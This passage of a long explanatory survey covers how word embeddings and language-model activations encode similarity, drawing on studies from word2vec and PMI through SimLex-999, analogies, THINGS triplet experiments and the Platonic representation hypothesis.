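| Total | 18 | 12 | 15 | 45 |

By chance, "cat" and "vet" would occur together 15 × 12 / 45 = 4 times. They actually do so 6 times, so their PMI is log(6/4), or 0.41. "Cat" and "engine" occur together once instead of the expected 5 times, which gives −1.61. A common simplification, positive PMI, sets all negative values to zero:

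| | fed | vet | engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0 |
| dog | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |

If we treat each row as a vector, the cosine similarity is about 0.90 between "cat" and "dog" and 0 between "cat" and "car". The table has no entry for "cat" together with "dog", so their vectors can be similar even if the two words never appear in the same sentence.

Levy and Goldberg justify dropping the negative values by arguing that people easily associate Canada with snow but find it much harder to think of things Canada is *not* associated with, such as deserts. Keeping the negative values changes the example's cosines to 0.99 for "cat" and "dog" and −0.63 for "cat" and "car".

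The proof assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its ideal value. In practice they have far too few. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary of 189,533 words makes a table of about 36 billion cells, but their vectors had at most 1,000 dimensions. Word2vec then can't match every ideal value, and it fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones.

They also built vectors directly from the table, without word2vec, and compared both kinds with people's ratings of word pairs. The best correlation with the MEN ratings was 0.735 for vectors from the table and 0.716 for word2vec, and with the WordSim-353 ratings it was 0.691 and 0.666. The closeness of similar words therefore comes from the counts, and a neural network is only one way to extract it.

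### Which patterns survive the compression

Levy and Goldberg's result did not establish which solution word2vec learns when its vectors have too few dimensions for an exact one. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) answered this for a close approximation of word2vec in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. They simplified the training objective, gave each word a single vector for both of its roles, and adjusted how much weight each pair receives. This let them derive a formula for the vectors at every moment of training.

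The simplified program factorises a slightly different table. Its entries are

(n − E) / (½(n + E))

which is the difference between the actual and expected counts, divided by their average. For "cat" and "vet" this is 2/5, or 0.40, almost the same as the PMI. For pairs that rarely meet, the two measures diverge. "Cat" and "engine" get −1.33 instead of −1.61, and a pair that never occurs together gets −2, where PMI is minus infinity. A program that tries to fit PMI values directly wastes most of its effort on these extreme negative numbers.

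Karkada and colleagues trained 200-dimensional vectors for 10,000 words on two billion tokens of Wikipedia and compared several methods. They used analogy questions of the form "man is to woman as king is to what?"

| Method | Analogies solved | Correlation with MEN | Correlation with WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Factorising the new table | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
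| Factorising positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Factorising plain PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

Factorising PMI exactly gives much worse vectors than word2vec, so it is misleading to say that word2vec simply factorises PMI. But positive PMI matches people's ratings of word similarity about as well as word2vec does, and falls behind only on analogies. Explaining why similar words are close therefore takes less precision than explaining why the vector differences between word pairs in analogies are parallel.

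Any such table can be broken down into patterns of different strengths, and the formula also shows that the program learns these one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a pattern of strength λ takes roughly (1/λ) log(λ/s²), where s² is the size of its random starting value, so a pattern twice as strong takes a little more than half as long. Once the dimensions run out, the program learns no more patterns.

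On Wikipedia, the strongest patterns were topics. The words closest to word2vec's first direction were names such as "jones", "scott" and "gary", which are typical of biographies. The second direction was about government and the third about geography. By the hundredth direction, the closest words ("il", "northern", "di", "worker") had no obvious theme. If the main directions represent topics, words from the same topic will be close even when they refer to very different things. Tests against human judgement found this problem.

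### Similar or only related?

The usual test ranks pairs of words by the cosine between their vectors and compares this ranking with people's ratings. The result depends on what the raters thought they were rating. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014), in *SimLex-999*, point out that "coffee" and "cup" score 6.8 out of 10 in WordSim-353, higher than "car" and "train", even though coffee and cups have very little in common, while cars and trains both have wheels, windows and engines and carry people. The instructions for WordSim-353 did not clearly separate similarity from association, and even told raters to count words with opposite meanings as similar.

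Hill and colleagues distinguish similarity, which connects "cup" and "mug", from association or relatedness, which connects "coffee" and "cup". Most similar things are also related, but related things are often not similar. They examined word pairs from a large experiment in which people wrote down the first related word that came to mind. In more than 10% of these pairs, such as "refrigerator" and "food" or "lung" and "disease", the two words were far apart in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a taxonomy. Words that are similar but not strongly related are harder to find. One kind is a common word with a rare synonym, such as "camel" and "dromedary".

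SimLex-999 was designed to test similarity alone. Its 999 word pairs (666 of nouns, 222 of verbs and 111 of adjectives) were rated by 500 native English speakers, who were told to ignore mere association. About 50 people rated each pair, and different people's ratings had a correlation of 0.67, according to *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017). "Movie" and "theater" score 7.7 in WordSim-353 but get a low rating in SimLex-999.

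All the models that Hill and colleagues tested captured relatedness better than similarity, and most of their difficulty came from pairs that are strongly related but dissimilar. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu, 2016) reports a correlation of only 0.38 on SimLex-999 for a skip-gram model trained on 14.5 billion tokens of web text. Word2vec's 0.698 on WordSim-353 came from training on different text, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

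A model can score higher than the agreement between two human raters without being better than people. Hill and colleagues note that one model had reached 0.713 on WordSim-353, while two human raters agreed at only 0.611 on average. But the model was compared with the average of all raters, which is less noisy than any single person's ratings. If the raters' errors are independent, one rater should correlate with the average of many at about √0.611, or 0.78. The same calculation for SimLex-999 gives 0.82, far above 0.38.

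How context is defined makes some difference. Hill and colleagues found that models captured similarity better when they learned from grammatical relations instead of all nearby words. This makes sense because "car" and "bike" can both be the object of "park", while "petrol" can't, even though it often appears near "car". They found no evidence that a narrower window also helps, although some earlier researchers had suggested it would.

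### Why opposites are neighbours

Antonyms, words with opposite meanings, are a harder case because grammatical relations do not separate them either. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". Almost any sentence that allows "hot" also allows "cold". *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019) reports that in GloVe, another set of word vectors based on co-occurrence, the nearest neighbours of "small" include "large" and "big" as well as "tiny" and "little".

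Nguyen and colleagues measured how well cosine separates synonyms from antonyms, using 2,100 word pairs, half of each kind. With skip-gram vectors, a randomly chosen synonym pair had a higher cosine than a randomly chosen antonym pair 64% of the time for adjectives, 66% for nouns and 65% for verbs, compared with 50% for guessing.

The contexts of opposites do differ a little. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, "conception" occurred with "formal" and its synonyms but not with "informal", while "rumor" occurred only with "informal" and its synonyms. Contexts that occurred with both, such as "issue", hide the difference. *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) also found that ordinary word vectors contain some information that distinguishes antonyms from synonyms. Plain cosine captures little of it because it sums over all dimensions, and the few that separate the opposites have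 little effect on the total.

To improve the separation, Nguyen and colleagues changed the training objective using dictionary lists of 363,309 synonym pairs and 38,423 antonym pairs. The success rate rose to 90% for adjectives, 72% for nouns and 81% for verbs, and the correlation with SimLex-999 rose from 0.38 to 0.59. The improvement came from hand-compiled word lists, so it does not show that more could be learned from the same text alone.

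### King − man + woman

Word2vec became famous for another regularity. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" often gives a result close to the vector for "queen". Mikolov and colleagues made a test of 19,544 analogy questions like this one. Some concern meaning, such as countries and their capitals, and others concern grammar, such as "hand" and its plural "hands".

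The main criticism is that the usual scoring rule excludes the three input words from the possible answers. Levy and Goldberg's formula, for example, searches the vocabulary without them. An invented example in two dimensions shows why this matters:

- man (1, 1)
- woman (1, 0)
- king (5, 1)
- queen (6.5, 0)

King − man + woman is (5, 0). This point is 1 unit from "king" and 1.5 units from "queen", so the nearest word is "king", which is the wrong answer. If "king" is excluded, the nearest word is "queen", and the answer counts as correct. But "queen" is also the nearest neighbour of "king" itself, so you could find it without using "man" and "woman". Questions about plurals are especially easy to answer this way, because "rats" is likely to be near "rat". A fair test should therefore report how often the starting word's nearest neighbour is already the right answer.

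In the 2025 work, Karkada and colleagues found another weakness in the analogy score, which can stay high while the parallel between word pairs gets worse. As they added dimensions, the result of "japan" + "paris" − "france" moved further from "tokyo", but "tokyo" remained the closest word because the other words had also moved away.

There is still a real regularity to explain, and Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offer a simple theory. They define accuracy without excluding any words. In their model, a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, and each attribute affects the word's contexts independently of the others. Independent effects on a probability multiply, and the logarithm in PMI turns the product into a sum. If the two values of each attribute are equally common, then

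PMI(i, j) = δ + γ₁a₁b₁ + γ₂a₂b₂ + …

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the attributes of word i, written as +1 or −1, and b₁, b₂ and so on are those of word j. Each γ measures how strongly an attribute affects context, and δ is a constant. If each word's vector has coordinates √γ₁a₁, √γ₂a₂ and so on, the dot products of these vectors reproduce the table apart from the constant. Changing "male" to "female" then alters one coordinate by the same amount in every word, so the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen".

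The same formula gives the cosine between two words as 1 − 2p, where p is the share of the total γ that belongs to attributes on which the words differ. Suppose royalty and gender are the only attributes, and royalty affects context twice as much. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, which has a third of the weight, so their cosine is 0.33. "King" and "man" differ in royalty, which has the other two thirds, so their cosine is −0.33. Both pairs differ in one attribute, but how close the words are depends on how much that attribute affects context. Antonyms can be close together for the same reason. If "hot" and "cold" differ only in an attribute with 5% of the weight, their cosine is 0.90.

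Korchinski and colleagues note that their model does not cover words with several meanings, such as "bank", or attributes that form hierarchies. But its predictions hold even when much of the data is missing or noisy. In a simulation with 12 attributes, they kept only 15% of the possible words, which removes more than 97% of the co-occurrence table, and added noise to the rest. Analogies still worked very well. With real counts from Wikipedia, they deleted the co-occurrences of the pairs that make up an analogy, such as "king" with "queen", and accuracy barely fell.

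### Months in a ring

Many concepts vary along a scale instead of having two values. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied words for times and places. How often two months are mentioned together in Wikipedia, relative to chance, depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. For example, January and February appear together about as often, relative to chance, as June and July.

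That regularity determines the shape of the vectors. In a table of the twelve months, each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The patterns that make up such a table are always waves, and the strongest ones here are the slowest, which rise and fall once a year. There are two of them, a cosine and a sine, so the main coordinates of month number m are proportional to

(cos(30° × m), sin(30° × m))

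These points form a circle with the months in order. In these two dimensions, neighbouring months have a cosine of 0.87 and months half a year apart have a cosine of −1. Weaker, faster waves bend the circle in additional dimensions. The theory predicts an open curve for years in history, which do not repeat, and a curved, map-like sheet for places. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word vectors, in text embedding models and in the activations of a large language model.

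They then removed all co-occurrences of one month with another from the Wikipedia table, which had 25,000 words, and made 1,000-dimensional vectors from what was left. They left "May" out of the analysis, presumably because it is also a common verb. The other months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors came close to the deleted month-to-month values.

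This is possible because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not. The deletion removed only 144 of 625 million cells, and the seasonal pattern remains in the rows of all the seasonal words. Compression also helps, because 1,000 dimensions can only capture patterns that many words share, whereas vectors with as many dimensions as there are words would reproduce every cell, including the deleted ones.

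### From words to whole contexts

Language models predict the next token from everything before it, rather than factorising a table of neighbouring words. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the earlier account to this case by treating concepts as the main patterns in which tokens follow which contexts. Two contexts become similar if the same words tend to follow them, just as "cat" and "dog" become similar because they share neighbours.

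A long context, however, almost never occurs twice. A 500-word passage that appears once in the training text has exactly one next token, which may differ from the next token of a passage with a similar meaning. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) point out in *Structure Before Collapse* that existing theory predicts neural collapse after long training when every input has a single correct label, as such a passage does, and all labels are equally common. In neural collapse, inputs with the same label end up at the same point, and the points for different labels are all equally far apart. With eight labels, the cosine between any two of these points is −1/7. A photograph of a car would then be no closer to one of a truck than to one of a dog.

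To see what happens before training reaches that point, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on three artificial languages. In the simplest one, each of 800 inputs consisted of a unique number, a shade such as "dark red" and a shape such as "small circle". The model had to predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The labels themselves did not indicate that "red circle" has more to do with "red square" than with "blue star". At intervals, they calculated the similarity matrix of the final activations and compared it with two ideal matrices, one based on shared colours and shapes and the other only on the labels.

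After 30 passes through the data, red things were close to other red things and circles to other circles. For some models, the correlation with the first ideal matrix was almost 1. By 10,000 passes, this structure had weakened and the activations had moved towards the equal spacing that neural collapse predicts. The larger models showed both stages more strongly, so the early structure was not due to limited model capacity.

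The other two languages were more like real ones. In one, the classes of the subject and verb together determined the possible objects, much as a cat that devours something is more likely to devour tuna than a cookie. In the other, the relevant word depended on the sentence's nested structure. In both languages, semantic structure again rose early and later declined, but it did not collapse as completely. In the nested language, models with 8 or 16 dimensions kept more of this structure than wider ones. The label-based arrangement was generally strongest near the output, and traces of meaning could remain in earlier layers.

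Zhao and colleagues present this as semantic structure that appears without shared next tokens. That is true of whole inputs, each of which has one label, but not of their parts. "Dark red" and "light red" both occur in inputs with the labels "red circle", "red square", "red triangle" and "red star", so they share contexts in much the same way as "cat" and "dog". The simpler model they use to explain the effect supports this reading. It only adds the vectors of the input tokens and scales the sum to length 1, yet it goes through the same two stages.

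It is unclear how far the collapse applies to large language models. The artificial models were trained on the same small dataset thousands of times, while a large language model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times and may never get past the early stage. Real text also contains many short contexts that recur with different next words. Zhao and colleagues raise both points and leave them to future work.

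### Can shared contexts join a split concept?

The experiment with the months shows that two items can be close without ever occurring together, as long as enough other words connect them. This partly answers the worry that the pieces of a fractured concept may end up far apart because they belong to different contexts. For a concept of counting that is split between bricks and apples, words such as "total", "more" and "left" could play the role that "ski" and "beach" play for the months. If the two pieces shared no contexts, their rows in a table of positive PMI would have a cosine of 0.

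Most real cases will lie somewhere in between, and the formula 1 − 2p suggests what to expect. Suppose there are only two attributes, "counting" with 30% of the weight and the kind of object with 70%. Counting bricks and counting apples then have a cosine of −0.40, while counting bricks and describing bricks have a cosine of 0.40. A search for the nearest neighbour of counting bricks would therefore return describing bricks instead of counting apples. With the weights reversed, it would return counting apples. The example shows that sharing a concept is not enough to make two pieces close, though it extends a theory of word vectors to activations inside a network, where researchers have not tested it in this form.

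Shared contexts also put words that aren't synonyms close together, such as "coffee" and "cup" or "hot" and "cold", and no cosine-similarity threshold reliably excludes these pairs while keeping true synonyms.

Near the output, neural collapse can bring the results of separate mechanisms close together when they lead to the same next token. For example, "three bricks and six bricks make" and "three apples and six apples make" both lead to "nine". Closeness at an earlier layer, before the network has computed the next token, would be better evidence of a shared concept.

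## Everyday objects: comparing models' similarities with people's and with each other's

People use numerical scales differently when they rate the similarity of word pairs. The odd-one-out task avoids scales by showing a person three objects and asking which is least like the other two. The third object also gives a context for comparing the other two. In a set with a cow, a tractor and a violin, the cow belongs with the tractor because farms have both, but if a lion replaces the violin, the cow belongs with the lion.

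The largest set of answers comes from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects with pictures that Martin Hebart and colleagues assembled. After discarding careless responses, they had about 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people, only 0.44% of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. The similarity of two objects is the share of all triplets containing them in which people keep the two together. Because nobody saw most of the triplets, researchers estimate this share by fitting an embedding to the answers they have.

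### From vectors to choices and back

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, describe how to compute a choice from vectors. One takes the dot product of each pair, keeps the pair with the highest value together, and calls the remaining object the odd one out. Here are three invented vectors whose coordinates stand for "animal", "farm" and "vehicle":

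- cow (1.5, 1, 0)
- lion (1.6, 0, 0)
- tractor (0, 1.2, 1.5)

The dot product is 2.4 for cow and lion, 1.2 for cow and tractor, and 0 for lion and tractor, so the tractor is the odd one out. People don't all agree, so a fitted embedding predicts a probability for each choice. It raises e to the power of each dot product, which gives 11.0, 3.3 and 1, and divides each result by their sum. The tractor is predicted to be picked as the odd one out 72% of the time, the lion 22% and the cow 7%.

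Fitting runs this calculation in reverse. The usual method, sparse positive similarity embedding, gives every object random positive coordinates and then adjusts them to minimise

−Σ log [ exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / (exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)) ] + λ Σ |x|

In each triplet, i and j are the objects the person kept together and k is the one they rejected. The first part is small when the embedding gives people's choices a high probability. The second part adds up all the coordinates and pushes as many as possible to zero, with a strength set by λ. Suppose someone rejects the lion in the example above. The embedding gave that answer a probability of only 22%, so the adjustment moves the cow's vector towards the tractor's and away from the lion's. It adds 0.78 times the tractor's vector and subtracts 0.72 times the lion's, both multiplied by a small step size.

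The coordinates can't be negative, so dimensions can't cancel each other out, and most are easy to name. The human answers give 66 dimensions, including "animal-related", "food-related", "red" and "tubular". A language model's output vectors can be stretched and its activations shrunk without changing its predictions, but the same can't be done here, because each object has only one vector and stretching it would change the predicted choices.

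### Giving the test to language models

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave two models from 2023 the same 4.7 million triplets. GPT-3.5 received each object's name and a short description, while Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the pictures. The researchers fitted a 66-dimensional embedding to each model's answers and compared it with the human embedding.

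| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices by the same system predicted correctly | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Highest possible score, given inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects assigned to the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that match a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |

The first row shows how well each embedding predicts further choices by the *same* system. It therefore measures how orderly each system's answers are, not how well models agree with people. Random guessing would give 33.3%.

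The last two rows concern agreement with people. For the category test, Du and colleagues took 1,112 objects in 18 categories, left out one object at a time, and assigned it to the category whose average vector was nearest. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. A dimension counts as matching if its correlation with a human dimension is above 0.4.

GPT-3.5 did better than Gemini on categories but had fewer human-like dimensions. Its embedding separates vegetables from fruit, and frozen treats from hot drinks, but has no dimensions for colour or shape. People often choose by colour, such as by grouping two red things. This difference comes partly from the experiment's design, because people saw a picture of each object, while GPT-3.5 was given a general description that might not mention colour.

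Image networks differ from people in the opposite way. Mahner and colleagues computed 20 million choices from the activations of VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs, and fitted an embedding to them. Human raters judged that most of the dimensions derived from people's choices were about meaning, while more of the network's dimensions were about appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other image networks showed the same tendency. What a network learns from therefore influences which objects in the same set lie close together.

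Du and colleagues measured models' similarities for 48 objects in two ways, by asking the models questions and by computing cosines between their vectors. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the similarities from the answers had a correlation of 0.55 with the cosines between its final activations. For Qwen2-VL, a model that takes both images and text, the correlation was only 0.38. Qwen2-VL's answers also matched people's similarities much better than its cosines did (0.70 against 0.42), though for Llama the difference was negligible (0.51 against 0.49). Part of Qwen2-VL's gap probably arises because its vectors came from the part of the network that handles the image, before the language model processes it. Even so, human-like answers don't prove that the distances at any particular layer are human-like.

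Du and colleagues used brain scans, which don't depend on anyone's choices, to measure which photographs produced similar activity in small patches of the brain. They then compared these similarities with those in each embedding. Gemini's embedding matched the brain about 85% as well as the human embedding did, and GPT-3.5's about 60% as well. But they had to use features from CLIP, a separate network trained on images and captions, to place the photographs in each embedding, so some of the match may come from CLIP. CLIP alone doesn't explain why Gemini's embedding did better than GPT-3.5's.

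### Similarities inside the network

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, took concept vectors directly from the activations of Llama 3 70B. They gave the model examples of a description followed by an arrow and the matching word, then a new description and arrow. They used the activation at the last arrow, in the second-to-last layer, as the concept's vector. Using descriptions avoids the ambiguity of words such as "bat". The model named the right object 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24.

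The cosines between these vectors match human judgements far better than those between word vectors. On SimLex-999, the test that separates similarity from association, their correlation with human ratings was 0.776, compared with 0.464 for FastText, a successor to word2vec, and 0.513 for a set of vectors with one entry for each dictionary sense. By the estimate given earlier, a single human rater would correlate with the average of all raters at about 0.82, so the model agrees with people nearly as well as an individual rater does.

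The comparison favours the language model, because it reads a definition of each concept while FastText has only the word. Definitions of "cup" and "mug" are likely to share some words, and a definition of "coffee" won't describe a container. The result shows that the network can turn a description into a vector with sensible neighbours. It is weaker evidence about the vector the network computes when "coffee" appears in ordinary text. Xu and colleagues note that models don't necessarily use these representations when they generate text.

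On the THINGS triplets, Llama's vectors predicted individual people's choices 52.4% of the time. Guessing gives 33.3%, and disagreement between people limits any method to about 67.7%, so Llama's vectors got 56% of the way from chance to the maximum. FastText got 30% of the way and the sense vectors 48%. Llama's vectors did worst when people's choices depended on colour or texture.

### Good categories, poor typicality

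Objects can fall into the right groups even if the distances within each group are wrong. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested the groups and the distances separately. They digitised three classic psychology experiments from the 1970s, in which people judged how typical 1,049 items were of their categories, 34 in all. A robin, for instance, is a typical bird, and a bat is a very poor example of one. They then compared these judgements with the vectors of more than 40 models.

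For the first test, a clustering program sorted the items into as many groups as people use. The score was adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement with the human categories and 1 for perfect agreement. Scores averaged about 0.45 for the models' input tables and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. Choosing the best of many layers inflates the second figure somewhat, but all the models did better than chance. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, a 2018 network with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, and word2vec was competitive with modern models' best layers.

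They measured the cosine between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated these cosines with the human typicality ratings. Most correlations were below 0.2. BERT reached 0.38, and word2vec and GloVe also did better than most large language models. The layers that best separated categories matched the typicality ratings even less well than the input tables did.

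Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress concepts more aggressively than people do and lose detail. The typicality test is too narrow to establish this. A category name is used differently from the names of its members, and "bird" is much more common than "robin", which can distort the cosine between them. Measuring each item's distance from the average of its category would be a more direct test.

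Other evidence suggests that the detail is present but overall cosine similarity doesn't capture it. Xu and colleagues asked Llama to rate members of a category on a single property, such as the size of animals, and took an activation for each member. For size, they drew a direction from the smallest animal to the largest (from "ant" to "whale") and measured how far along it each animal lay. Across 52 category-property pairs, the median correlation between these positions and human ratings was 0.82. Asking about the property surely made it more prominent in the activations.

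When searching among near neighbours, the broad region is therefore more reliable than the exact order within it. The closest vectors to "robin" will probably include birds, but which bird comes first may have little to do with which one people consider most similar. A search for the pieces of a fractured concept would have to distinguish them from other members of the same category, and plain cosine captures such fine differences poorly.

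### Which models are most like people?

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave a version of the triplet task to 77 open models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 THINGS objects in the form "Which item is most similar to x: y or z?" They fitted a 30-dimensional embedding to each model's answers, then rotated, shifted and rescaled each embedding to match the human one as closely as possible. Finally, they calculated how much of the variation in the human embedding each model's embedding explained (R²).

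Instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests, best predicted how closely a model's similarities matched people's. Larger models also matched people better, but size was not a significant predictor once the analysis accounted for instruction tuning, the width of the layers and the length of text a model can handle. Models trained on images did not match people better, and in the combined analysis they matched slightly worse. These results are correlational, and the sample contained few models trained on images. A repeat with 213 emotion words gave similar results for instruction tuning and layer width.

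Instruction tuning may reorganise a model's concepts, or it may only make the model better at answering the questions used to measure them. A model that hasn't learned to answer questions will give more random answers, which produce a poor embedding however good the underlying vectors are. The match with people also had a correlation of 0.68 with scores on a test of instruction following. Measuring activations before and after tuning would help to separate the two explanations.

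General ability does not reliably predict how well a model matches people, either. Several open models with much lower benchmark scores matched people better than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did, and FastText also did notably well. Models can evidently learn much of the broad structure of everyday objects from word statistics, as word2vec's success on categories also suggests.

### When the similarities change with the task

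All these studies test whether a model's similarities match people's. A fractured concept could still pass such a test if the test reached only one of its pieces. Testing whether a model's similarities stay consistent when the task changes is more revealing.

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, asked this about 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They used three tasks. One was to list and check the features of each item, another was to choose which of two items is more similar to a third, and the last was to rate the similarity of each pair from 1 to 7. The human feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium, and the other answers from workers in the United States many years later. Suresh and colleagues compared the distances between items from each pair of tasks. The figures show how much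 of the variation in one set of distances the other explains:

| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and triplets | 96% | 72% |
| Features and ratings | 84% | under 50% |
| Triplets and ratings | 72% | under 50% |

The structure of similarities between concepts is stable in people across tasks, languages and populations, but not in GPT-3, even though all its answers came from one network. GPT-3's feature lists explained 89% of the variation in the human feature lists, so they resembled people's lists more than they resembled GPT-3's own triplet choices.

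Fracture, as Kumar and colleagues define it, would be expected to produce this result. If a network uses one representation of "lizard" for every task, each task should reveal roughly the same neighbours. If it uses one piece for listing features and another for rating similarity, the two pieces can have different neighbours. Suresh and colleagues suggest a related explanation. People seem to use a common core of conceptual knowledge in all the tasks, while a transformer recomputes each word's vector from the surrounding text and may have no such core.

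However, GPT-3 could have produced the same figures from a single representation that one task expressed poorly. Its ratings also agreed badly with people's answers, explaining only 14% to 51% of the variation, while its features and triplets explained 69% to 89%. This suggests that the problem was the rating task. GPT-3 may have represented a lizard as similar to a gecko but failed to convert that similarity into a number from 1 to 7.

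Unreliable answers would have the same effect. Suppose two tasks draw on the same distances, but one has a reliability of 0.8 and the other 0.5, where 1 means that repeating the task gives identical results. The expected correlation between the tasks is √(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.63, so each would explain only 40% of the variation in the other. The agreement between two differently worded versions of the same task would therefore be a useful baseline. If rewording the rating question changes the answers as much as switching to triplets does, the instability does not come from separate pieces for separate tasks.

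The broad split between tools and reptiles explains much of the agreement in the human data, and the triplets and ratings showed comparatively little structure within each group. Thirty items from two categories are too few to show how stable human concepts are in general.

Later work partly eases this concern. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, sounds and other sensations. The ratings correlated with people's in all six datasets and reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral arrangement of musical pitch. Language models can therefore rate pairs on a scale, although this study tested sensations rather than everyday objects such as lizards and hammers.

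Xu and colleagues tested whether similarities inside the network stayed stable when they changed the examples that came before each description. The similarity matrix of the THINGS concepts after one example correlated 0.80 with the matrix after 120 examples, and the correlation rose to 0.97 with 24 examples. The model named more objects correctly as the matrix stabilized. But changing the examples is a much milder test than changing the task, because the model was still turning descriptions into words in every condition. A separate piece of a concept that serves some other purpose would not have been used.

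Du and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.55 between Llama's answers and its cosines, so the method still matters in a newer model. None of these studies repeats the comparison of three tasks. The best test for fracture would be to collect activations for the same objects during all three tasks, compare the similarity matrices, and then change the vector for one object to see whether the answers change in every task.

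### Do models agree with each other?

Xu and colleagues also compared the similarity matrices of 67 language models. Models good at naming objects from descriptions had similar matrices, while the matrices of poor models differed from those of the good models and from each other. Models whose matrices were closer to Llama 3 70B's did better on a range of language and reasoning tests, with a correlation of 0.83.

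This fits the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. They argue that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. A photograph of an apple and the word "apple" are two shadows of the same object. If apples and trees occur together in the world, they will also occur together in photographs and in sentences, so both kinds of network can learn the same similarities. The mathematics is the same as for word vectors. Huh and colleagues showed that, under idealised conditions, certain training methods produce similarities equal to the pointwise mutual information between events.

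Huh and colleagues mainly measured how many nearest neighbours an item has in common in two networks. Better language models shared more neighbours with image networks. But the highest score was about 0.16, on a scale where 1 means identical neighbours, and they left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

### The Aristotelian correction

Some of the apparent convergence comes from the way researchers measure it. Suppose two networks with nothing in common each assign random vectors to 100 items in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Within each network, the vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so each item is similar only to itself, and the similarity matrix has large values on the diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere. A measure that includes the diagonal will give the two networks a high similarity score. Wider networks can therefore look more alike without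 sharing any knowledge. Deeper networks can also look more alike by luck, because a researcher who compares every layer of one with every layer of another and reports the best match has more chances to find a high score.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They used shuffled items to find the level expected by chance, and then rescaled the real score:

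calibrated score = (observed − threshold) / (maximum − threshold)

The threshold is a value that shuffled data rarely exceed, and negative calibrated scores count as zero. If the observed score is 0.40, the threshold is 0.25 and the maximum is 1, the calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.20.

After this correction, most of the convergence in measures of overall shape disappeared. Items still had similar neighbours in networks trained on images and networks trained on text, but the distances between those neighbours did not match. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on local relations between things rather than on one global geometry.

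This is the more useful kind of agreement for finding a split concept, because the search depends on near neighbours. But if the pieces of a concept lie in distant regions of one network, comparing it with another network can't reliably show how those regions should fit together.

### Context moves concepts in similar ways

The comparisons so far give each concept one position. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, also studied how that position changes with context. They tested 23 language models from six families on about 1,000 words. Each word appeared in a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept:", and in five others about its category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. A word's displacement is the activation in one of those five sentences minus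 the activation in the neutral one.

Words moved in different directions and by different amounts. Words with many close neighbours moved less, and concrete words such as names of objects deviated less from the average direction than abstract words did. These correlations were modest, mostly between −0.2 and −0.4.

A context displaces different words in partly similar directions, although Hu, Niu and Varma stress that no single direction describes its effect. The displacements they measured typically lay 38° to 50° from the average direction, whereas unrelated directions in such a large space would be about 90° apart. Subtracting the average displacement would therefore remove a good part of the context's effect, but leave a remainder that differs from word to word.

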